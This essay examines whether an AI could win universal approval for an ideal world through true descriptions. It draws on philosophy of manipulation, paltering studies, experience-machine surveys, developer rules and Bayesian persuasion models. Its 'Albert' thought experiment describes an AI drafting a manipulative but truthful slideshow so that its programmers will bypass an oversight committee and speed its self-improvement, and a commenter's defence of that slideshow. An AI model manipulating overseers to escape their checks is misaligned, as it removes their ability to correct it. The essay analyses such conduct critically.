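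In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to a version of this objection by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A tactless person who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. This reply doesn't work for a listener who is tactless and content to stay that way.

Shemmer uses two examples to show what an informed advisor can and cannot pass on. In the first, adapted from Bernard Williams, a person is about to drink petrol that she believes is gin. Her advisor can tell her what is in the glass, and since she already wants to live, she has a reason to put it down. In the second, she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the advisor cannot justify telling her to want vanilla, because nothing she already wants gives her a reason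 to. In his view, her general wish for pleasure cannot supply that reason, because the theory was supposed to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desires. He concludes that what an advisor can reasonably want for us depends on what information she can reliably convey.

An ideal world would contain things of both kinds. A listener whose son is ill will understand at once why a world with a cure is better. But if the world's greatest attraction is an art form that takes forty years of training to enjoy, an accurate description of it may not appeal to her. The vanilla example is less convincing for a listener who likes trying new things, since the new art form would satisfy that desire. But she would be voting for it because it was new, without seeing what was good about it.

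### When listening changes the listener

Giving a listener all the relevant information may change them so much that the person persuaded is not the person who started listening. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations that full-information theorists remove play a basic part in shaping what we value. For example, an evening with a friend means something partly because we have a limited number of evenings.

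Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) applies a similar idea to descriptions of worlds. People can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and Armstrong thinks they can take in far fewer without a fundamental change in their values. When a commenter asked for evidence, Armstrong asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without it changing their values at all.

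The commenter answered that the lecture would mainly change instrumental values, meaning what people value as a means to other things. Armstrong replied that on many subjects people have no final values until somebody presents them with the problem. They then form some, often influenced by how the question was put, and keep them. His example was whether Soviet and American journalists should be able to visit each other's countries. In a 1948 survey of Americans by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 36 percent would admit communist reporters to the United States when asked about that first, compared with 73 percent when first asked about American reporters in communist countries.

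The survey shows that the order of questions can change an answer, but not that the change lasts. The order may also have reminded people of a principle of fairness they already held. Still, a full account of a new civilisation would take much longer than the few seconds a survey question takes.

Premise 3 becomes ambiguous if the listener's values change as she hears the description. She might reject a world that was ideal by her original values, or approve of one that served none of them because the description taught her to like it. Her approval supports the argument most clearly when the world serves both her old values and her new ones. But it would be too strict to reject every change in values. Someone who learns that a certain animal can suffer may start caring about how people treat it, and most of us would call that learning. A shorter description would change her values less, but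 it would also leave out more of the world.

### Worlds beyond description

Armstrong's post is mainly about a "hellworld", his term for a world of very low value by our standards, such as one where large numbers of simulated people are tortured. It might seem irresistible to someone who didn't look closely. He thinks an AI that set out to build such a world could make its bad parts too complex to describe to us, and he sees no reason why the worlds we can't describe should all be good.

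Armstrong then supposes that a second AI is friendly and trustworthy, and speaks only in ways that increase our understanding. This AI could trivially summarise what was wrong by telling us, "This is an indescribable hellworld." Armstrong argues that it could also tell us roughly which value the world violates and how that value was derived, because a world can count as bad by our values only if there is some way of establishing what they are, such as extrapolating them. Since our values come from us, he finds it hard to see how a world could violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise to us.

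One commenter accepted that some art is bad even though he couldn't explain why, and suggested that a world could be bad in the same way. He compared this indescribable badness to Gödel's theorem, which shows that some mathematical statements are true but have no proof within a given formal system. He also imagined a world like ours in which animals secretly feel pain far worse than anything humans have known. Armstrong replied that the commenter had just described what was bad about that world. This is a good answer to the animal example, but it doesn't show that every bad world can be described in this way. As the commenter noticed, nobody could give a clear counterexample, because giving one would mean describing it.

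A summary also differs from the description the ideal-world argument needs. If an AI tells a listener that a world violates a value she would hold after long reflection, she has to trust its account of that reflection. Another commenter suggested that a summary could be more like a proof, giving a small part of the information about a world that is enough to show the result. She could then check the result instead of trusting the AI. Nobody in the exchange explains how to write such a proof of how good a world is.

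The opposite of the hellworld is a world that is extremely good in ways nobody can explain to us. Armstrong's reasoning partly applies here too. If a world is good by our values, a trustworthy AI should be able to indicate which values it serves. One could go further and say that if a future still seems bad after long study with the best tools for understanding it, it probably is bad. This assumes that, with suitable help, we can judge anything our values apply to. That assumption seems safer for values we hold now than for ones we would acquire only after centuries of change.

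Showing that a world is good may also take more information than showing that it is bad. A listener can reject a world after learning of a single atrocity in it. To approve of it with good reason, she has to know that it contains no atrocities, which is a claim about the whole world. A short summary can therefore justify rejection more easily than approval.

One could rescue premise 2 by choosing only among worlds that listeners can understand. But the best of those worlds may be much worse than the best world overall.

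### A good world that frightens people

A listener who understands the description may still dislike it. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future in which things had gone well would shock us in at least some ways, just as our world would shock a visitor from several centuries ago. The visitor would enjoy parts of our world and find others disgusting or frightening, and some of what horrified him would be moral progress.

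The visitor might come round after a few years of living here and talking to people, but someone who only hears a description has to vote while the shock is fresh. Strangeness is a poor guide to whether a future is good, because a terrible future would also be strange. She could reasonably ask for explanations of the strangest parts before voting, but if each explanation depends on others, she may need the ten-year lecture after all.

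A writer could also make the description less alarming by saying little about the strange parts. This may win her approval, but the description would then omit the details she would have wanted to know.

### Experience machines and the pull of the present

A listener attached to the present may refuse a better world. The best-known experiments on this use Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974. The machine can give a person any experience she likes, and she believes it is real while she is connected. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, and took this as a sign that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

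Most people refuse the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own version, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking participants to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, 54 percent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, 13 percent when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Most should have left in every version if they cared above all about reality, or for Monaco if they cared above all about pleasure. De Brigard inferred that people want to keep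 the life they know. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as an explanation.

The samples were small; the 13 percent was 3 people out of 24. Basil Smith also objected that De Brigard's story treats relationships differently from Nozick's, since a person who leaves the machine loses hers. According to Weijers, Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference made the attachment to the status quo look larger than it was, though some of it remained.

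In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers had called the usual refusal of the machine an irrational preference for things to stay the same. In the later surveys he tried to remove this preference in stages. Rewriting the story to cut out distractions lowered the share who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the student would do, lowered it by another 12. In the final version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither choice would keep things as they were, and the share fell by 12 more points. A similar pair of surveys the year before had found the same 12-point gap, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

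Attachment to the present seems to account for a fair part of the refusals, though far from all. The percentages can't be used to predict how people would vote on an ideal world, because these were choices about one life in a machine and an ideal world need not contain any deception. The refusals are still some evidence that people tend to hold on to what they have even when the alternative promises more of what they enjoy.

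Not all of this is bias. A mother who refuses to swap her family for a happier one is not miscalculating. If the ideal world would end those relationships, she may value it less than the present, which would make premise 1 false. If it would preserve them and she still refuses because any change feels like a loss, premise 1 can be true while premise 4 is false.

### Wanting people to make their own future

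A listener could also object to an AI bringing this world about, even if she likes everything in it, because she thinks people should work out their future for themselves. Nozick gave a related reason for refusing the experience machine when he argued that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that how good a world is depends partly on its history. If the listener values self-government this much, the ideal world for her is one that people build themselves, perhaps with an AI that cures diseases and otherwise doesn't intervene.

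But this makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. If the people in that world are to decide how it develops, the AI can describe the starting conditions and the rules but must leave much of the rest open. It might be able to predict what they would choose, but telling them in advance could influence their choices or make them feel less like choices. The listener would have to approve of a world that was incomplete for a good reason, and trust its future inhabitants as well as the description.

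### Disbelief and disapproval

A listener may say no because she doesn't want the world described, or because she doesn't believe she would get it. The engineers count both answers as votes against, although she is rejecting the world itself only in the first case.

Many people don't accept the facts of a thought experiment, even though its author stipulates them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of the students in Weijers's study who refused Nozick's machine appeared to reject part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople showed failures of imagination, such as adding features that were not in the story.

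It is sometimes hard to tell whether people refuse because of their values or because they aren't picturing the scenario as described. When students said the machine seemed scary or unnatural, Weijers treated the answer as a sign of an overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it, so the answer could be an honest statement of what the student valued.

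Disbelief would probably be a bigger problem in the engineers' hall, where the promises come from a machine that might have its own reasons for making them. The engineers know that their AI can't lie, but the listeners have only the engineers' word for it. A true description might therefore fail to persuade someone whose values the described world would serve perfectly. Disbelief can also lead people to vote yes, since someone who never expects to see a pleasant world loses nothing by approving it.

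A forum post proposes *UtopiaBench*, a ranking of written visions of the future that scores each text separately for how good, how specific and how plausible it is, so approval is measured apart from belief. The scores are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. People can vote, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 scores new entries automatically. The only result in the post is that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came first. The benchmark's creator didn't think the essay was a great vision of utopia and wasn't satisfied with the AI voting either.

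A ranking like this could show that readers prefer one imagined future to another, but not that they would choose either over the present. Commenters also disagreed about what a description should contain. One wanted to exclude Amodei's essay because it cheerfully depicts a world whose problems have been solved without explaining how. He suggested that authors date events so that readers could spot the gaps. Another thought that a compelling comparison between two plausible futures was useful for planning even if nobody yet knew how to reach the better one.

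## When persuading with true statements is manipulation

A LessWrong thought experiment describes Albert, a young AI that slowly improves itself under its programmers' supervision. Albert wants to be friendly, and to be open with the programmers because it trusts them to catch its mistakes. While they are out, it finds signs on the internet of another AI, Bertram, which a Japanese financial company is letting improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it and endanger its friendly goals unless the programmers let Albert improve faster.

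Albert, an AI, prepares a slideshow that presents the facts as accurately and openly as possible. The programmers have signed a contract that forbids them to speed Albert up without an oversight committee's approval, and Albert predicts that after this slideshow they will keep to the contract and hope for the best. It then drafts a second version, with phrases that echo horror films the programmers have seen and passages that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. It predicts that after this one they will agree to speed it up immediately. The puzzle is which slideshow a friendly AI would show.

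The second slideshow need not contain a single false statement, so an AI that cannot lie could still use it.

One commenter defended the second slideshow, arguing that manipulating people is in their interest if they would certainly regret the decision they are about to make. Another replied that an AI able to predict their regret with certainty should also be able to explain it to them. The first answered that people can understand a danger without feeling it strongly enough to act. That does happen, for example to people trying to stop smoking. But Albert wanted to be open because it might be wrong, and the second slideshow would remove the programmers' check on Albert just when it was confident enough to overrule them.

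### Predicting a response

The same commenter claimed more generally that a speaker who can reliably predict your response cannot avoid manipulating you, because whatever the speaker tells you will influence you in a way the speaker knows in advance. Even putting the facts on slides instead of in plain text would count as manipulation if the AI expected the slides to produce a different response.

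A speaker can predict how a true statement will affect a listener without seeming to manipulate them. A doctor knows that her patient will take the antibiotics once he hears what the infection could do. A teacher knows that a good proof will convince his student. A friend knows that you will skip a party if she tells you your former boss is going. The doctor and the teacher even speak partly to bring about the response they predict. In all three cases, the prediction comes true because the listener responds sensibly to a fact. If the infection were harmless or the proof faulty, an honest doctor or teacher would have said something else.

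The commenter is right, though, that a speaker with this much foresight has no neutral option. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and her choice can affect what the patient decides. Saying nothing would affect it too. Some defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented) conclude that because a choice has to be presented somehow, deliberately choosing how is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the case of a man on a crowded train who cannot avoid bumping into people. That does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door as it closes.

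### The main accounts

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Some manipulation works by pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. A description of a world puts little pressure on anyone, so the most relevant accounts of manipulation here are those about how an influence affects a person's judgement.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, and so would Armstrong's coloured flashes. But Albert's programmers would think about what they saw on the slides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a strict version of this account also misses guilt trips and exaggeration, which most people call manipulative. A looser version that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation would include dressing up for an interview.

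Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the horror-film phrases well, because the programmers would feel alarmed without knowing why. It doesn't fit nagging, since a teenager who pesters his parents for a phone hides nothing from them.

In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery that goes beyond false beliefs. In his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. The standard for attention is especially useful for judging true statements, since a person can have only true beliefs and still be thinking about the wrong ones.

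Noggle originally measured the shortfall by the manipulator's own standards. By that measure, an AI that sincerely thought terror was the right response to Bertram would not be manipulating the programmers by terrifying them. It would be manipulating them if it exploited a mathematical misunderstanding that it recognised as one. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, measure the shortfall objectively. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover pressure, by treating all manipulation as a way of inducing mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging makes the mistake of acting against her better judgement. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

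### Manipulating with good reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) uses a series of cases to argue that a speaker who gives people good reasons can still be manipulating them, contrary to what the accounts above suggest.

In one example, a doctor has decided that a scarce treatment would be wasted on a very ill woman of ninety, who insists on having it. He doesn't want to hurt her by saying so, and instead tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients who have the treatment do not survive. He knows she would still insist if he said that 90 percent do. She decides against it. The doctor has used a true statement to exploit a weakness she already had, her sensitivity to how the odds are worded.

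In another case, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James does not cloud his cousin's thinking. One could still say that he exploits a bad reason, because Jacques is wrong about what would follow from atheism.

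Gorin's next case is meant to rule out that reply. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. So that you will believe it, he spends the time until then giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Everything he led you to believe was true, and you believed it for good reasons. Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating you, because a manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is a good one. Good reasons often work very well, so manipulators will often use them.

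One can object that the man's plan was manipulative but his advice was not, since the same advice would have been innocent if he had never meant to lie. Gorin could accept that it would have been innocent in that case, because on his view the same words can be manipulation from one speaker and not from another. His other example of this kind is less convincing. A presidential candidate who cares only about global warming adopts a set of popular and correct policies, argues for them well, wins, and then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. The voters did not know what she really stood for, so hidden influence explains what is wrong at least as well as Gorin's account does.

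Klenk similarly sees manipulation as negligent influence. A manipulator chooses his method for some reason other than helping the other person see what she has reason to do. He may not want her to make a mistake, but he doesn't care whether his method helps her see those reasons.

In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen reviews attempts to define manipulation and suggests that perhaps none can succeed. He prefers to say that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees. The engineers could accept this and still use the definitions, since each identifies a feature they would want to know about before relying on a vote.

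### Four people describe a city

Suppose four people use only true statements to describe the city from earlier, where nobody goes hungry but everyone lives under a permanent curfew.

- The complete speaker mentions everything that could change a listener's verdict, including the curfew.
- The selective speaker wants approval, so he describes the food, the parks and the hospitals and leaves out the curfew.
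- The tailoring speaker chooses different facts for each listener.
- The scripted speaker praises the food supply because his employer told him to, and would have praised it during a famine.

| Does the speaker manipulate? | Complete | Selective | Tailoring | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No, if his methods are open | Yes | Yes, if listeners can't easily tell | Only if a hidden motive is enough |
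| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes | Depends on which facts he chooses | No, unless he aims to mislead |
| Disregard for reasons (Gorin, Klenk) | Only if he is complete merely because it works | Yes | Depends on why he chooses them | Yes |

On the strict bypass account, the selective speaker isn't manipulating his listeners, because they reason about what he tells them. This makes the account a poor guide to true descriptions, where the main danger is what the speaker leaves out.

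Tailoring can be a courtesy. A surgeon who tells a pianist about a small risk to her fingers, but doesn't dwell on it with other patients, gives each patient the information that matters to them. The tailoring speaker might do the same by telling parents about the city's schools. But if he mentions the curfew only to people who never go out after dark, he is choosing his facts to avoid objections. He and the surgeon both adapt to the listener, so to tell them apart we need to know how they choose what to say.

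The scripted speaker is a problem for Noggle's original account. The speaker is not trying to give anyone a false belief, and the food supply happens to be good. Yet his praise gives listeners no evidence about the city, since he would have said the same thing if the food supply were bad. Gorin and Klenk can explain why his praise is objectionable even though it is true.

A well-meaning speaker can also be selective. If the city's records showed an alarming number of burglaries only because its residents trusted the police enough to report them all, he might leave the figure out to stop listeners from drawing the wrong conclusion. They would end up with a more accurate picture of crime in the city, but he would have decided for them how to weigh a fact they might have wanted to weigh themselves. He could avoid the problem by giving both the figure and the explanation, if there were time.

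### Experiments on paltering

Psychologists use the term *paltering* for the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which passively leaves something out. In their example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate and wants a strong bargaining position. She tells the candidate that more than 100 people applied and that she interviewed the ten strongest. Both statements are true, but they falsely suggest that she has other good candidates.

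The research consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly on negotiation, and Time reported that they had more than 1,750 participants in all. The NZ Herald reported that 52 percent of experienced negotiators on an executive course at Harvard Business School admitted to paltering. Rogers and colleagues found that negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied outright. Those who paltered tended to get a larger share of the gains than honest negotiators, but were more likely to reach no deal and to harm their reputations.

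Palterers, who mislead with true statements, thought the tactic more ethical than lying because what they had said was true. Once their targets found out, they judged it about as harshly as a lie, and more harshly still when the misleading statement had been a reply to a direct question.

Part of the paltering paper's data is in some doubt. In 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other work. She denies committing misconduct. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the paper's data. In it, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in only the second pilot study, and the fourth did not know. If the 52 percent comes from that pilot, it deserves more caution than the experiments' results.

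The experiments show that a speaker who is barred from making false statements can still deceive people effectively. They tested people bargaining with other people, so they do not show how well an AI could mislead with true statements. An older study by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson, which Rogers and colleagues cite, suggests why asking questions may not be enough to prevent this kind of deception. In a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, buyers who did not ask directly about the fault never learned of it.

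### An AI that ignores its influence

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, which develops an idea he worked out with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong looks for a rule that an AI could follow. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war in September 1983 by deciding not to report a satellite warning of five incoming missiles. Armstrong imagines that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs for breakfast instead of porridge. Merely knowing this doesn't take away Petrov's freedom. But something seems wrong if a person serves him porridge to determine his decision, even though somebody had to choose his breakfast.

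An AI butler that knew about the porridge could not avoid influencing Petrov, since sending him off hungry would affect him too. Armstrong suggests that the butler should be indifferent to this influence, meaning that it would know how each breakfast affected the decision but would ignore that when choosing one. Armstrong leaves the exact definition of indifference for later work.

Indifference makes sense for breakfast but is harder to apply to a description, because nobody can explain anything well while ignoring how the words affect the listener. A more workable rule might have the AI consider how its words affect the listener's understanding, but not whether they lead her to approve. This would rule out the second slideshow, which Albert drafted to win approval. But the rule would work only if the AI could separate the listener's understanding from her verdict, and the two are often connected.

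A commenter under the post proposed a different test. If you ask an AI to help you buy shoes, and you would end up with blue ones no matter what you had wanted, it is probably manipulating you. A good adviser helps you act on your preferences, so different preferences should lead to different shoes. Someone pointed out that the shop might have only blue shoes left, in which case an AI that simply told you the truth would also leave you with blue ones. The commenter had offered the test to help people think more clearly about manipulation, not as a definition without loopholes.

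Another suggestion was that the butler could tell Petrov what it knew about porridge, so that he could resist the influence if he didn't want it. This is an appealing way to deal with hidden influence, but it becomes less practical as the AI's knowledge outgrows what it can explain.

Another reader asked what would be so bad about an AI serving porridge to prevent a nuclear war. Most philosophers would agree that manipulation is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clear case for influencing Petrov, but said that some people, including him, value not being manipulated. Albert could claim the same exception, but only Albert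 has judged that Bertram is such a threat.

### Explaining and manipulating

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between manipulation and explanation. A well-meaning and very intelligent AI that wanted to inform you would simplify by omitting some details, including arguably relevant ones, stressing whatever helped you understand, and playing down whatever would only confuse you. A clever manipulator would do the same, and could do it without saying anything false. Armstrong thinks an AI could manipulate people even by telling them the whole truth, if it chose the order in which they heard it.

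The only difference Armstrong can find is whether people end up with a better understanding. But an AI rewarded for producing understanding would be aiming to put people into a particular mental state, and he says we would then be rewarding it for manipulating us.

A commenter objected that this makes teachers manipulators, even though they aim to improve their students' understanding and seem able to measure it reasonably well. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular education as indoctrination. Without endorsing their view, he argued that we use some of our own values when we decide what counts as education. He added that people tend to become more individualistic and less attached to tradition as they understand more, which he generally welcomes but others might not.

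Aiming at a mental state is not enough for manipulation. On the accounts of Noggle, Gorin and Klenk, a teacher who gives students reasons to believe what is true is not manipulating them. Armstrong's claim that our values are involved is harder to dismiss. Another commenter on *How much can value learning be disentangled* suggested testing understanding by how well a person can predict things. Someone who had heard only about the city's parks and hospitals would do well on questions about parks but badly on questions about going out at night. The test would expose this gap only if the examiner thought going out at night mattered enough to ask about.

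The commenter also warned that a speaker can draw attention to some of a listener's competing motives and not others. A listener who values both safety and freedom might approve of the curfew because the speaker had just spent an hour talking about crime. She could understand the curfew perfectly, so testing her knowledge would not reveal the problem.

Armstrong thought two things could help. Developers could ban the most extreme practices, and an AI whose values were close to ours would have less need to manipulate us. The second is of little use to the engineers, who are asking people to vote because they don't know the AI's values.

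### Measuring against ideal deliberation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in a forum exchange that one could judge a message by how far it moves a person from the view they would reach through idealised deliberation. Suppose a listener now has a 50 percent chance of approving of some world, but would have a 30 percent chance after thinking about it in the best possible way. A message that raises her chance to 90 percent increases her distance from the ideal from 20 percentage points to 60. A message that lowers it to 35 percent helps her by reducing that distance to 5 points.

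Christiano thought that spotting a harmful message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker might generate many messages and pick the one he expects to work best on a listener, but an equally capable AI on her side could predict how that message would affect her. The AI could then treat her new opinion as weaker evidence of what she would think on reflection. If the AI knew everything the attacker knew, he could not expect to push its estimate of her considered view in a direction he chose.

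Christiano acknowledged that the main difficulty is that nobody has a definition of the ideal process. He thought it more accurate to see deliberation as something people do together than as one person thinking alone and undisturbed. On that view, other people's arguments are part of the process, not interference with it. The other participant in the exchange worried about an AI that imitated ordinary conversation about philosophy while steering the listener towards a chosen conclusion. The conclusion might be false in a way that neither the listener nor her own AI could detect. If her AI protected her by blocking changes of mind that it did not expect, it might also block real moral progress.

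Christiano's argument about defence also assumes that the two AIs are roughly equally capable, but the engineers' AI may be more capable than anything they could use to check it.

A further problem arises if the measure compares only the listener's final verdict with the one she would reach after ideal deliberation. If ideal deliberation would lead everyone to approve of the ideal world, coloured flashes that made everyone approve of it would score perfectly. The measure could count the flashes as manipulation only if it also compared the listener's reasons with those she would have had after ideal deliberation.

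### Developers' rules

*Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI systems, considers truthful AI as one of several possible safeguards and concludes that none is completely effective. AI companies have written rules that require more of their models than literal truth.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It separately defines manipulation as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It also warns that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

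The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the users' understanding. It also tells models not to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints.

Both sets of rules forbid leaving out the curfew to win approval, and count against Albert's second slideshow. Anthropic's rule on manipulation mostly concerns the means of influence, and combines the bypass account with something like the hidden-influence account. OpenAI's rule against having an agenda mostly concerns the speaker's purpose, so it is closer to Gorin's account. Neither company can require its models to mention everything, so a model still has to judge what is relevant. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave,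 and are not evidence that an unfamiliar AI behaves that way.

### What the accounts imply for the universal persuader

Suppose an AI has found a true description of an ideal world, leaving out nothing that would change anyone's verdict, and that every listener understands it and approves.

On the bypass account, persuading people with a true description of an ideal world is not manipulation, because the description works through their judgement. On Noggle's account, it is also not manipulation as long as their beliefs are true, their hopes suit the world described, and they are attending to what matters. The second condition could fail even if the description is complete, because it could excite people more than the world deserves.

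To apply the hidden-influence account, we need to know more about how the AI wrote the description. It might have tried a billion ways of ordering the same facts on simulated listeners and kept the one that nobody resisted. Real listeners probably wouldn't guess this. The AI could remove the objection by telling them about the search and showing them some of the other versions. Some listeners might then change their votes.

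For Gorin and Klenk, whether the AI manipulated its listeners depends on why it chose those words. If it used the truth because that worked best for winning unanimous approval, it manipulated them, even though they were right to approve. It did not if it chose the same words because they showed people what the world would be like. The two descriptions could be identical, so the engineers couldn't tell from the text which kind of AI had written it.

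A persuader fails the blue-shoes test if its listeners would still have approved had their values been different. Here, everyone approves because the world described suits the values they actually have, so the AI can persuade them all and still pass. The engineers cannot change people's values to check this, but they could have the AI describe several worlds, including some they already knew to be bad, and see whether the votes changed.

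## How far a choice of true statements can move people

Economists have calculated how much a speaker can gain by choosing what to tell a listener who reasons perfectly, and psychologists have measured how much AI systems shift people's opinions.

### Persuading a listener who knows the rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a speaker can gain by controlling information when the listener is rational and knows what the speaker is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows all this and wants only to reach the right verdict.

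The same reasoning applies to a vote on a proposed world. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the world is good, and approves only if that chance is at least 50 percent. The speaker wants her approval whether or not the world is good. If he tells her nothing, she never approves. If he commits to an inquiry that always reveals the truth, she approves 30 percent of the time.

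He can do better with a less exact inquiry. Let it report "favourable" whenever the world is good, and with probability *q* when the world is bad. By Bayes' rule, after a favourable report:

P(good | favourable) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

A world that gets a favourable report has at least a 0.5 chance of being good as long as *q*, the chance that a bad world gets one, is no more than 3/7. If the speaker sets *q* at exactly 3/7, the chance of a favourable report is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The listener now approves 60 percent of the time, and half of the worlds she approves are bad. Nobody has lied to her, and she knew the value of *q* from the start.

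An inquiry can have this effect just by examining the wrong thing. Suppose nobody goes hungry in any good world, and nobody goes hungry in three out of every seven bad ones, such as the city under curfew. An honest investigation that looked only at hunger would then win approval 60 percent of the time.

The speaker can't raise the figure further. Before hearing a report, a rational listener can't expect it to move her belief in a particular direction, so her possible later beliefs must average out to her present one. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she approves only at 0.5 or above, she can approve at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60 percent of the time, whatever inquiry the speaker designs. A listener who requires 0.9 approves at most a third of the time, and under the speaker's best inquiry one in ten of the worlds she approves is bad.

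So no speaker can be sure of persuading a listener like this who starts below her threshold. But following the inquiry doesn't make the listener right more often. If she ignored it and always voted no, she would judge 70 of 100 worlds correctly. If she follows it, she correctly approves 30 good worlds and rejects 40 bad ones, which is also 70.

A unanimous vote is harder to win. Suppose a second listener starts from the same 0.3 but needs 0.75 before she approves. To get both votes with one public report, the speaker has to satisfy the more cautious listener, which means lowering *q* to 1/7. Both listeners then approve 40 percent of the time, and a quarter of the worlds they approve are bad.

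### What the speaker needs

These figures assume that the speaker chooses the inquiry before he knows how it will turn out, that he cannot hide or alter the result, and that he and the listener begin with the same probability. Kamenica (2019) explains in a later review that the theory concerns people who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally.

The speaker also has to know what will convince the listener. If the listener in the first example needed a probability of 0.51, the inquiry with *q* at 3/7 would never win her approval. Matthew Robertson finds a similar problem in the courtroom version, where a prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion cannot persuade her at all.

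*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* is about a listener who can't tell whether a report comes from an independent institution or from the speaker himself. In the example, the result changes suddenly when the chance that he dictated the report passes 3/7. Below that, he can still get approval 60 percent of the time by making the genuine inquiry stricter. Above it, a favourable report never persuades her, even if the genuine inquiry is perfect, because too many bad worlds would receive one. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that the engineers' AI controls its own reports should therefore reject every world it offers.

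The model also requires someone to define the set of possible world states. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post by an economist new to AI alignment, connects the model with the dangers of persuasive AI. One doubt in the discussion is whether anybody could define this set in most real cases. It is easy when the choice is between guilt and innocence, but nobody has a list of all the ways a civilisation might go wrong.

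### When silence gives the speaker away

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor avoids learning what he would rather not report. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied speakers who already know the facts and can prove them, but may keep quiet.

Suppose the quality of a world is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The speaker knows the value, can prove it, and wants the listener to think it is as high as possible. If the listener took silence to mean an average world, at 50, every speaker with a better world would prove it. Only speakers with worlds below 50 would stay silent, so the listener should take silence to mean 25. Speakers with worlds above 25 would then speak up, and so on down the scale. In the end, only a speaker with the worst possible world has nothing to gain by speaking, so the listener infers from silence that the world is as bad as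 it could be.

The same logic limits the speaker who faced a listener with a prior of 0.3. If he knows whether his world is good and can prove it when it is, the listener can treat a missing proof as a sign that the world is bad. She then approves 30 percent of the time and makes no mistakes.

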